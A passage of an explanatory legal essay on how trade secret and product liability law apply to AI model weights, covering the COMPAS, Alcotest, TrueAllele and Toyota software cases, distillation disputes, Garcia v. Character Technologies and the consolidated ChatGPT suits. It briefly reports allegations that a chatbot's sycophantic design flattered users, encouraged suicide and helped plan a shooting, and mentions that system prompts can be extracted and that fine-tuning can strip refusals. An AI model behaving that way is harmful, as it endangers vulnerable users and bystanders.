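A regulator could conveniently collect test results and a hash of the weights file when a developer applies for a licence. If courts struck the licence down, the regulator would have to collect them on release day or later. CDT considers duties that apply after publication more likely to survive in court, although a duty to publish safety information can raise a question of forced speech. Striking down the licence would also protect the release of the open-weight models that outside researchers rely on.

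### Rules for hosted models

Rules on hosted models, such as which customers a developer may serve or which answers it must filter, mostly don't restrict publishing the weights. Disputes over these rules are therefore about the outputs and the people who want to read them. A Lawfare article on the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models similarly distinguishes between controls on weights, on dangerous content and on any access to a running model.

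EFF, which represented Bernstein, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did. The comparison is inexact because Bernstein wanted to publish his own work, while a customer who loses access to a hosted model has lost a service. The customer's claim depends on the right to receive information, and it is strongest when the government cuts her off from particular subjects.

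The government has the most freedom when it regulates what people do with a model. CDT worries about licensing, but accepts that the state can audit models used in decisions about jobs, housing or credit, and can prosecute people who use models to commit crimes. A health regulator could order a hospital to stop using a spam filter until it let urgent messages through, and the developer would have little basis for a free speech complaint.

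## When has trade secrecy kept software from inspection?

A developer can keep its weights secret without any copyright or free speech claim, and trade secret law gives it a remedy against anyone who takes them. That secrecy can also prevent an accident investigator from inspecting them. American courts have faced a similar problem in cases about a sentencing tool, a breathalyser, DNA software and a Toyota's engine software.

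### The definition applied to weights

Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. According to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, these other people are those who could profit from the information. A fact that every AI company knows is therefore not a trade secret, even if the public doesn't know it.

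Weights that never leave the developer's servers meet this test "comfortably", as the lawyer Sarah Tishler (2026) writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Rivals would pay a great deal for them and cannot look them up. Chambers lists the precautions a careful owner takes, such as encrypting files, limiting which staff can open them and watching for unauthorised extraction.

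Serving a model over the internet does not end the secrecy of its weights, provided users cannot readily recover them. The spam filter would fail this test if it displayed its scores, because they reveal its weights. Users of a large hosted model see its answers but learn little about its weights.

System prompts are more exposed than weights. In *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (Written Description, 2025), the law scholar Camilla Hrdy notes that courts defer heavily to passwords and to terms of use that restrict customers. But she doubts that a company has taken reasonable measures to protect something a user can extract with simple prompting. The company OpenEvidence has nevertheless called its system prompt a "crown jewel" and sued two other companies, accusing them of attacks meant to extract it. An incident investigator may need the prompt as much as the weights.

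Once a developer publishes its weights, they are no longer secret, whatever the licence says. The developer can still keep the training data and methods secret, even from an investigator.

Model weights fit trade secret law much more easily than they fit copyright. The objections to copyright are that no person wrote the numbers and that they serve a purely practical function. Neither objection applies to trade secrecy, which has no human author requirement and covers formulas and methods. The owner does not have to register anything or deposit a copy, and protection lasts as long as the secret does. However, the owner has no claim against a rival who independently trains an equally good model or works out the secret by studying a product on sale.

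### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when competitors do it to them. A competitor needs only an account and a very large number of queries. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his American company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

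As of May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision on whether distillation is theft of a trade secret. The distiller's defence is reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works. The American Bar Association's *Reverse Engineering* (2017) describes the practice as uniformly accepted, even when the product contains trade secrets. The developer replies that it never handed over a product to take apart and only sold answers to customers who had agreed not to use them to build a competing model.

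The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants had used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes in four days from a public website. Anyone could look up a quote, but the Eleventh Circuit held that collecting them on a scale no human could manage might well be improper. Tishler thinks a court could easily reach the same result for distillation.

The comparison is imperfect because someone who collects enough quotes ends up with a large part of the database, while a distiller ends up with different weights that behave similarly. The developer would have to persuade a court that the model's ability is itself the secret, even though the developer sells that ability to anyone with an account.

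If courts decide that bulk querying against the terms of service is improper, an uninvited safety tester could face a trade secret claim as well as a closed account. An auditor's queries, such as the machine-written prompts in the AuditBench experiments, can look much like those of someone distilling the model. Tishler makes a similar point about companies that test their own model against a rival's, since they also send structured queries in bulk and store the answers.

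### A sentencing score nobody could check

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending on three scales of one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the scores, among other reasons, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five of supervision.

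Northpointe would not reveal how COMPAS calculated its scores. Loomis argued that this denied him due process, because he could not check whether the information used to sentence him was accurate. His expert, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS compares a defendant with a wider group of people, and that the judge did not know whether the group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld Loomis's sentence. The court held that judges may consider a COMPAS score as long as it does not determine the sentence, and the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. Reports that contain the scores must now carry a written warning. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* in Today's General Counsel, the warning covers the tool's proprietary nature and its lack of validation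 in Wisconsin.

Judges therefore receive a notice that the method is secret, but not the method itself. The court had agreed to decide whether a judge could use such a score, not whether Northpointe should explain its method to an expert in confidence. One sentence about the comparison group would have answered Thompson's question, without any need for the source code.

### A breathalyser that passed its tests

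Twenty people charged with drunk driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing device. Its manufacturer, Draeger, refused to let them see the source code. The state's Supreme Court had appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master to hear the evidence. Without the code, he had to rely on black-box tests, in which testers give the machine samples of known alcohol content. The Alcotest did well on these tests, and after four months of testimony he found it reliable.

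In *State v. Chun* (2007), the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a code review after Draeger joined the case. The defendants could propose an independent software company to do the review at their own expense. Draeger could object, and King would choose if the two sides disagreed. The reviewers had 90 days to report.

The main fault was in how the machine handled a third breath. The Alcotest measures every breath twice, with infrared light and with a fuel cell, and reports the lowest acceptable reading. If the results from the first two breaths are too far apart, it requires a third, which makes six readings. The programmer had left room for only four, so the machine could lose the fuel cell reading from the second breath. If that reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead. The machine drops the last digit, so if the lost reading was 0.079 and the next lowest was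 0.083, it would report 0.08 instead of 0.07, which is below the legal limit.

Draeger's own expert identified the error, and its programmer admitted making it. The court estimated that as many as 5% of people tested would ordinarily need a third breath. Tests with known samples had not exposed the error because the individual readings were accurate and the error was in choosing between them.

The two independent reviewers also missed that the software sometimes raised the fuel cell's reading to compensate for ageing, by up to a quarter of the gap between the two measurements. Draeger's programmer disclosed this adjustment, which undercut the company's marketing claim that the measurements were independent. The judges accepted the adjustment as scientifically sound. However, someone had switched off a feature that shut the machine down after a catastrophic error, and the judges ordered the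 state to have it restored.

In *State v. Jane H. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that Draeger's breath-testing device was generally reliable, subject to several conditions. The state had to recalculate every result that involved three breaths and have the software error corrected. Future software had to print its version on every report, only Draeger could alter the code, and the state had to give the public detailed notice of changes. An AI incident investigator would want similar rules for a hosted model.

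In 2013, lawyers for 20 drivers told New Jersey's high court that the state had not complied with the order to revise the Alcotest software, but the court upheld the test again, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

### DNA software and the terms of a review

In April 2017, two men fired into a group in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Some of the DNA samples were too poor for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, the company that makes TrueAllele. This program estimates how much more likely a DNA mixture is if it contains a particular person's DNA than if it contains a stranger's. Its results linked Pickett to the gun and the mask.

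Pickett asked for the source code before his lawyers questioned Mark Perlin, the co-founder of Cybergenetics. Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret and that its roughly 170,000 lines would take one person eight and a half years to read. He pointed instead to more than 30 validation studies and publications. Upturn, a group that supported Pickett, observed that the version used in his case was newer than all of those studies.

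By then the dispute was mostly about conditions. Both sides would have used a computer from Cybergenetics with no connection to others, and both would have excluded experts who worked for its competitors. They disagreed about nearly everything else:

| Condition | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A company representative and constant video recording | None specified |
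| Notes | By hand only, and handed to the company afterwards | Notes, screenshots and extracts for the expert's report |
| Running the code | Not allowed | Any software the expert needed |
| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1,000,000, and liability for all consequences | Civil and criminal sanctions |

Cybergenetics later let the expert keep the notes but kept most of its other terms. The trial judge sided with the prosecution. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision and ordered access under a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it. Judge Fasciale wrote, "Hiding the source code is not the answer." A defendant must first show a particular need for the material. The trial judge then considers the reasons for the request, how specific it is, and how the court could protect the company.

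The order also covered test records, bug reports and logs of changes to the software. An investigator could well learn more from the equivalent records for a language model than from its weights.

The ruling relied on problems with two similar programs, not on any fault found in TrueAllele. A federal judge had opened the code of New York City's own DNA tool, and the expert who later advised Pickett found that the tool did not carry out the method its makers had validated. The city's medical examiner had used it in thousands of prosecutions before dropping it. The court also cited coding errors in a rival program, STRmix. Its developer complained that some briefs in the case had described the software incorrectly (STRmix, 2021). *New Jersey appeals court rules that defendant can review the proprietary DNA* (Crowell Trade Secrets Trends, 2021) doubted that the ruling would have much effect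 elsewhere, because the court had stressed the decision's limits.

### Toyota's locked room

In September 2007, Jean Bookout lost control of the throttle of her 2005 Toyota Camry as she left a highway in Oklahoma. She pulled the parking brake, and the car left a 150-foot skid mark before it hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

Many other drivers were suing Toyota over sudden acceleration. Toyota called its source code its "crown jewels" but agreed in 2011 to show it to the lawyers in a large group of those cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011). The court sealed the security terms. One of the lawyers expected to hire up to 12 experts and spend as much as $1.5 million. Toyota said the review would show that no electronic defect existed.

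In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Michael Barr, an engineer hired by the plaintiffs' lawyers, recounts leading a team of seven that worked in a secure room in Maryland. Guards made sure that nobody carried paper in or out or wore a belt or a watch. The team had access to the software for about 18 months, and could run parts of it in a simulator and test their findings on real Camrys.

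In his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr explained that one corrupted value in the car's memory could stop a program identified at trial only as "Task X". This program passed the driver's commands to the throttle and also ran the main computer's fail-safe modes. If it stopped, the throttle could stick open while those safeguards were off.

NASA had reviewed the software earlier for the US road safety regulator without finding such a defect. Barr testified that Toyota had told NASA the program used 41% of a critical area of memory, but his team measured 94%. Toyota had also told NASA that the memory could correct its own errors, but the memory in this Camry could not. NASA also did not see the code of a separate chip that monitored the main computer. Toyota did not have a copy of that code, since a supplier had written it.

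Barr was a paid witness, and he could not name the exact defect that caused the crash, because restarting the car erased the evidence. He concluded that the failure of Task X was more likely than the alternatives. In October 2013 the jury awarded $1.5 million for each of the two women and found that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard". Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. According to the private research and consulting firm Safety Research & Strategies (2013), the plaintiffs' lawyer credited the verdict partly to the skid marks, which proved that Bookout had been braking.

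The secrecy continued after the trial. Barr's testimony and slides became public, but he doubted that anyone could find his 800-page report outside the court system. Other Camry owners whose cars ran similar software could not read the report, which was the fullest account of what was wrong with it.

### Inspection without publication

Discovery is the compulsory exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. A company cannot refuse it simply by calling something a trade secret, although the judge may limit who sees the evidence. The terms for inspecting weights would need to differ from those for source code, because pen and paper would be useless for a file of several billion numbers. The expert needs hardware that can run the model, her own testing tools, and permission to fine-tune a copy whose hash the court has matched to the version in the incident. She can do this without removing the weights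 from the inspection site, but the developer should not be able to watch her tests while she runs them.

A court can also use a neutral expert. New Jersey's special master could choose the software company if the parties did not agree, and federal judges may appoint their own experts. This would help the patient who missed an appointment because of the spam filter, since one patient probably could not afford a review whose cost hundreds of Toyota drivers could share.

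Protective orders apply only once someone has sued. Before that, an outsider needs either the company's consent or a statute that requires disclosure, and companies may object to the statutory disclosure on trade secret grounds. European evidence rules for product claims take a different approach.

Employees can act sooner because the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity, in section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code, also protects those who include the secret in a court filing under seal. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of its confidentiality agreements cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the act.

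Suppose an engineer learns that the spam filter discards hospital messages, and suspects that the company's advertising breaks consumer protection law. She can send the test results to the regulator in confidence. The immunity does not help her if she thinks the filter is dangerous but lawful, and it does not cover a leak to a journalist or an outside auditor. It is only a defence to trade secret claims, so it does not stop the company from dismissing her or excuse her if she broke into a computer to get the evidence.

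### Secrecy as protection against theft

Secrecy can itself be a safety measure. A spammer who knew the filter's two weights would leave out the links. Someone who stole the weights of a much more capable model could remove its refusals and use it for cyberattacks, and the developer could not switch off the stolen copy. Trade secret law also gives companies a commercial reason to invest in security, since an owner that does not take reasonable measures to protect a secret may lose legal protection for it.

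The law seems less able to deter theft. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. While at Google, Ding had founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

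In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found that the evidence did not prove Ding meant to help the Chinese government, and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison and ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He is appealing. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

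Ding took documents about computing infrastructure, whereas a thief who took weights would have a finished model. Imprisoning the thief would not get the file back, and a thief who works for a foreign government may never be tried in the United States. Encryption and access controls provide most of the protection.

Others argue instead that secrecy hides defects. Safety Research & Strategies contended that Toyota was concealing a "formula for disaster", not a valuable recipe. Secrecy explains only part of the Toyota case, because NASA had much of the code and still missed what Barr's team found. NASA had less time, lacked the monitoring chip's code, and relied on what Toyota told it. *Chun* is better evidence, because the Alcotest passed its tests for as long as Draeger kept the code closed, and the error was found within months of the order to open it.

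Inspecting weights may not reveal faults as readily, since white-box tools added little in the audit experiments. But the risk of theft comes from copying the file, and an expert can test a model without a copy. The risk of theft is also a poor reason to withhold test results or a description of the training data. For example, nobody could have misused the name of the state that supplied COMPAS's comparison group.

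A confidential inspection also does not forfeit the trade secret, since the statute requires reasonable measures rather than perfect secrecy. According to the Ninth Circuit, prosecutors do not have to prove that nobody ever disclosed the secret. Fear of losing legal protection is therefore a weak excuse for a developer to turn away an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

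## When have American courts treated software as a product?

Jean Bookout's lawyers got Toyota's software in front of a jury because it was part of a car, which is clearly a product. The patient who missed an appointment because of the spam filter can blame only the software. She can sue for negligence however the law classifies the filter, but she can claim strict liability only if it counts as a product.

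American judges usually start with the Restatements of Torts, summaries of state law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The second Restatement, from 1965, made sellers strictly liable for defective products, such as a tyre, a water heater, a chair or an insecticide. Section 19 of the third, from 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count when people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. A weights file is not tangible, so a claimant would probably have to argue that it qualifies in the same way as electricity.

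### Mushrooms and compasses

In 1988, two people picked wild mushrooms using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* as a guide. After eating them, both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected the plaintiffs' strict liability claim. Judge Sneed reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas are not. He thought strict liability made sense for physical goods because manufacturers can spread the cost of accidents and because carelessness is hard to prove. Applying it to words could deter people from writing at all. The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule, limited to books that teach a dangerous physical activity, but Sneed thought no judge could draw that line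 reliably.

The plaintiffs' better argument concerned aeronautical charts. Several courts had already held that these charts are products, and, like the mushroom guide, they are printed information that people rely on in dangerous situations. Sneed accepted those rulings but reasoned that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the guide was like a book on how to use a compass. He remarked that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product, but the remark isn't binding because the case didn't involve software. He explained in a footnote that a compass can be defective because it leads its owner over a cliff, even if it never explodes in anyone's hand.

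The spam filter is like the compass because nobody reads it for its ideas, and it fails by sorting a message wrongly. A chatbot that tells someone which mushrooms are safe is harder to place, because it produces much the same text as the book. But Putnam passed on what two British authors had written, and the ruling concerned only what a publisher owes its readers, whereas a chatbot's answer has no separate author for the reader to sue.

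### A good in sales law

Also in 1991, the Third Circuit held in *Advent Systems Ltd. v. Unisys Corp.* that software is a good under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that nearly every state has adopted. Advent made a system that turned engineering drawings into a computer database. Unisys agreed in 1987 to sell it in the United States but backed out within months, and Advent won a $4.55 million contract verdict. On appeal, Unisys argued that the software was a good, hoping to use the Code's rule against enforcing some contracts that state no quantity. The court agreed that the Code applied and ordered a new trial, but held that this contract satisfied the rule.

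The court distinguished the intellectual work of creating a program from a program stored on a medium, and compared the stored program to a compact disc of an orchestra's performance. Weights on a disk would easily pass that test, but a customer who only queries weights over the internet never receives them on any medium.

Even where weights are goods, the patient gains little. Sales law gives warranties to buyers, and sellers can usually disclaim them, as Timberline did with its bidding program. It does not determine whether someone outside the contract can sue in tort.

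### "Software is a service"

Software companies usually answer a strict liability claim by arguing that they provide a service. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically agreed. The 1984 California decision he cites for this held that the state could not tax custom software delivered on punch cards, because the customer was really paying for services. A judge deciding who should bear the cost of an injury has no obvious reason to follow a tax ruling.

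The argument that a model is a service is stronger for a hosted model than for an open-weight one. A customer who pays monthly to send text to a company's servers looks like the client of a service, while someone who downloads and runs a file has something more like an object. If courts followed this distinction literally, strict liability would apply to developers that publish their weights but not to those that keep them secret.

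The second defence is the economic loss rule, under which a person who has lost only money because a product worked badly generally has to rely on the contract and cannot sue in tort. Mortenson's $1.95 million shortfall on the hospital bid was a loss of this kind. The patient could avoid the rule if the delay made her illness worse, but a shopkeeper whose orders went into the spam folder probably could not. Many of AI models' mistakes, such as bad tax advice or a faulty spreadsheet, cost people only money, so product liability would not cover them even if every court agreed that models are products.

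### Design or content

Internet companies have a further defence in section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating them as the publisher of what other people post. Claimants responded by suing over how the companies designed their services.

In May 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour and hit a tree. Shortly before, one of them had opened Snapchat, whose Speed Filter let users display their speed on a photo. Snapchat also gave out trophies without explaining how to earn them, and many users suspected that a photo taken at 100 miles per hour would win one. The parents of two of the men sued Snap for negligent design.

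In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the parents' design claim proceed. Judge Wardlaw reasoned that a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from a publisher's duties, and that Snap could have met it without changing anything its users wrote. She did not decide whether Snap was liable or whether the parents had adequately alleged that the speed filter caused the crash. The parents could not blame Snap for showing the men other people's speeding pictures, because that would treat Snap as a publisher. As EFF stresses, a design claim survives only if it does not depend on what users post.

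*Lemmon* was a negligence case about immunity, but courts later applied its distinction to the question of what a product is. In 2023, a California state judge found that Facebook was more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge in California handling hundreds of claims about social media addiction asked whether each challenged feature resembled a tangible thing or an idea, rather than classifying a whole platform.

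Negligence claims have been more reliable for plaintiffs than strict liability claims. Bexis (2023), who writes for lawyers defending manufacturers, surveyed the fifty states and reported that claims over electronic data had largely failed under strict liability but had some success under negligence. The parallel social media cases in California's state courts followed that pattern. The judge rejected the strict liability claims in 2023 but let the negligence claims proceed, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The verdict does not bind other courts and did not settle whether a platform is a product.

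### A chatbot as a product

The fullest ruling on a language model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people. He grew attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, spent more and more time alone, and died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after his last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence, failure to warn, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment.

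In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the other claims continue. She was ruling on the defendants' request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so she did not decide whether the app caused the boy's death.

Conway held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" the mother's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She separated complaints about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report a problem, gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and did not let users exclude indecent material. She drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022),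 in which a Florida judge treated the Lyft app as a product because the injured man blamed it for distracting a driver and not for any idea it expressed.

Her reasoning is weakest where the groups overlap. She wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". By that logic, the mushroom collectors could have sued over the paper and ink, since the false information reached them only through the physical book. In *Lemmon*, Wardlaw rejected the reverse of this argument, refusing to treat every claim against Snap as a publishing claim merely because publishing is a cause of nearly everything Snap does. A stricter judge would ask whether an age check would have kept the boy off the app, which a jury could decide on evidence.

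Most of the defects on Conway's list are in the ordinary software around the model, such as age checks, reporting buttons and content settings, rather than in the weights. Only the human mannerisms are likely to come from training, and a system prompt could produce those too. A lawyer who wants to avoid basing a claim on content will naturally sue over the parts that programmers wrote, and may never need to examine the weights.

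### The refusal to call the outputs speech

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit because users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, just as a beer vendor had once been allowed to assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma prohibited from buying beer. But the company had to show that the chatbots' output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" that it was at this stage.

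The companies had compared the chatbots to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. Conway objected that they never explained the similarity. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. She relied on a concurring opinion by Justice Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and the model decides what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that example.

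Conway's refusal to treat the chatbot's outputs as speech was provisional, so the companies could have raised the argument again with better evidence. The refusal is also in tension with her decision to exclude "ideas or expressions" from the product, because one reason for keeping strict liability away from outputs disappears if they are not speech. She did not say how to classify a chatbot's words if they were neither protected speech nor part of the product.

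### Google as a maker of parts

Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on a conversational language model called LaMDA. According to the complaint, Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left to found Character Technologies that November. In 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

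Conway applied the rule that a firm which supplies a part can be liable for the finished product in two situations:

1. The part was itself defective and caused the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participated in building the part into the product, this made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

Garcia alleged that the model underlying Character.AI had been "invented and initially built at Google", that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. Conway ruled that these allegations were enough for the claim to continue. She also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly aided the wrongdoing. Google's researchers had written about the dangers of such models, and the company had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies instead of selling them on the same terms to everyone.

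A Google spokesman disputed the facts, saying that the company did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it" (The Star, *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide*, 2025).

No appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling. She refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 and kept most of the terms private, according to Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*. The ruling does not bind other judges, but Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats it as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to apply product law to AI software, and advises companies to prepare for that.

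### Firms that supply only weights

The component ruling matters most to developers whose weights are used in other companies' applications. Suppose the spam filter's developer sends the two weights to an email provider, which bins any message scoring above 0.5. If the patient sues the developer, she can argue under the first rule that the weights were already defective when they left the developer, since they score any email with a link as spam. She can use the second rule if the developer's engineers helped choose the cut-off. If the provider chose 0.5 alone and ignored advice to send doubtful messages to a review folder, the developer has a good argument that the provider created the danger.

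Conway's ruling contains a limit that open-weight developers will want to use. Conway concluded that Garcia had not alleged that Google supplied a component to the extent that Character Technologies had only used technology Google made publicly available. She compared this to an earlier case in which generic drug makers had copied the label of a brand-name company, which had not supplied a component to anyone.

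The limit may not cover downloadable weights. A rival who read Google's published description of LaMDA would still have needed to train a model, whereas someone who publishes weights supplies the trained model. A generic company also prints the label on its own packaging, while downloaded weights run inside the finished application. On the other hand, a developer that posts weights for anyone to use has no dealings with the company that later builds a companion chatbot from them, so it would rarely meet the second rule. The claim would then have to rest on a defect in the weights as published.

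Changes made after release would give the developer another defence. The second Restatement covers products that reach the user without substantial change, as the seller expected. A company that fine-tunes the weights until the model stops refusing dangerous requests has substantially changed the product. The hash of the released file would prove that the application ran different weights, though not which changes mattered. A developer could still be liable if it knew that its customers would fine-tune the model and that a little fine-tuning removed the safeguards, since product law usually requires makers to foresee common misuse.

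Price may also matter, because Section 19 refers to things "distributed commercially". A company that gives away weights to win customers for its cloud service is still doing business, but a university laboratory that posts them alongside a paper probably is not.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The next rulings are likely to come from California. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The parents of Zane Shamblin, 23, filed a similar suit in November. In December, another suit alleged that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and then himself. Ayanian notes that the Raine family rely on strict liability, arguing that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

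In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court brought twelve such cases together under one judge as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The claimants blame what they call ChatGPT's "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to agree with and flatter users, and say OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate testing. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the proceeding.

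Flattery is harder to classify as design or content than the missing age check was. OpenAI chose the training that made agreeable replies more likely, but it did not write any particular reply. A claimant can therefore describe the same words as content, because they appear in a conversation, or as the result of a design choice, because they follow from a tendency across all of the model's conversations.

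*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more people sued in San Francisco on 14 October and that their lawyers expect the cases to join the existing proceeding. On the same day, eight states filed separate suits, which mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. Courts can decide those claims without ruling on whether the software is a product, because consumer protection law also covers misleading statements about services. Florida's suit, filed in June, does however include strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn.

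A federal case in Florida raises the question of whether people who never used a chatbot can sue its maker. Vandana Joshi sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which Tiru Chabba died, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan it. If ChatGPT is a product, Florida law already allows bystanders to sue its maker, as a pedestrian can sue over a car's faulty brakes. Rinkerman notes that Joshi also tries to head off a section 230 defense by arguing that OpenAI creates ChatGPT's answers and so cannot claim immunity for information that somebody else provided.

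### A bill to settle the question

Congress could answer the classification question by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers in federal court. It has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

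The bill sets out four grounds for suing a developer. Two, careless design and inadequate warnings, are ordinary negligence claims, in which the claimant must prove a lack of reasonable care. The third covers broken promises about the product. Only the fourth, for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use, resembles strict liability. A deployer, meaning a company that uses the system or offers it to others, could be liable too if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Deployer liability would help claimants harmed by fine-tuned open-weight models, who otherwise have to work out which company's training caused the harm. States could keep or pass stronger laws.

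### Proving that weights are defective

A claimant who persuades a court that software is a product must still show a defect. Product law recognises manufacturing defects, failures to warn and defective design. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item that the others do not share, such as a cracked wheel. This seldom applies to weights, because every copy of the file is identical. A claimant can show a failure to warn without anyone looking inside the model. Garcia only had to allege that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the danger.

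Under the third Restatement, a claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The National Law Review suggests that language models may not fit this test because no programmer wrote the instruction that led to a particular answer. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in April 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another.

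This is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because the claimant has to offer a different set of weights that would have been safer, not find the faulty number. The training procedure can produce such a set without anyone understanding those weights.

The spam filter shows how. Its two training emails pushed the weights towards 0 and 1, so a hospital message with one link scores 1 and goes in the bin. The patient's expert adds a third training email, an ordinary hospital message with one link and no exclamation marks, and labels it as genuine. No pair of weights now fits all three emails exactly. The pair with the smallest total squared error is w₁ ≈ 0.073 and w₂ ≈ 0.390, which gives these scores:

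| Email | Correct score | Original weights | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (3 exclamation marks, 1 link) | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Friend (4 exclamation marks, no links) | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Hospital (no exclamation marks, 1 link) | 0 | 1 | 0.39 |

With the cut-off at 0.5, the retrained filter sorts all three correctly. It uses the same code and needed only one more email for training, so the expert has a strong case that the alternative was reasonable. The developer can reply that the new weights would also let through spam that contains one link and no exclamation marks. A jury would have to weigh that extra spam against lost hospital messages, as juries already do with similar trade-offs in the design of car bumpers and ladders.

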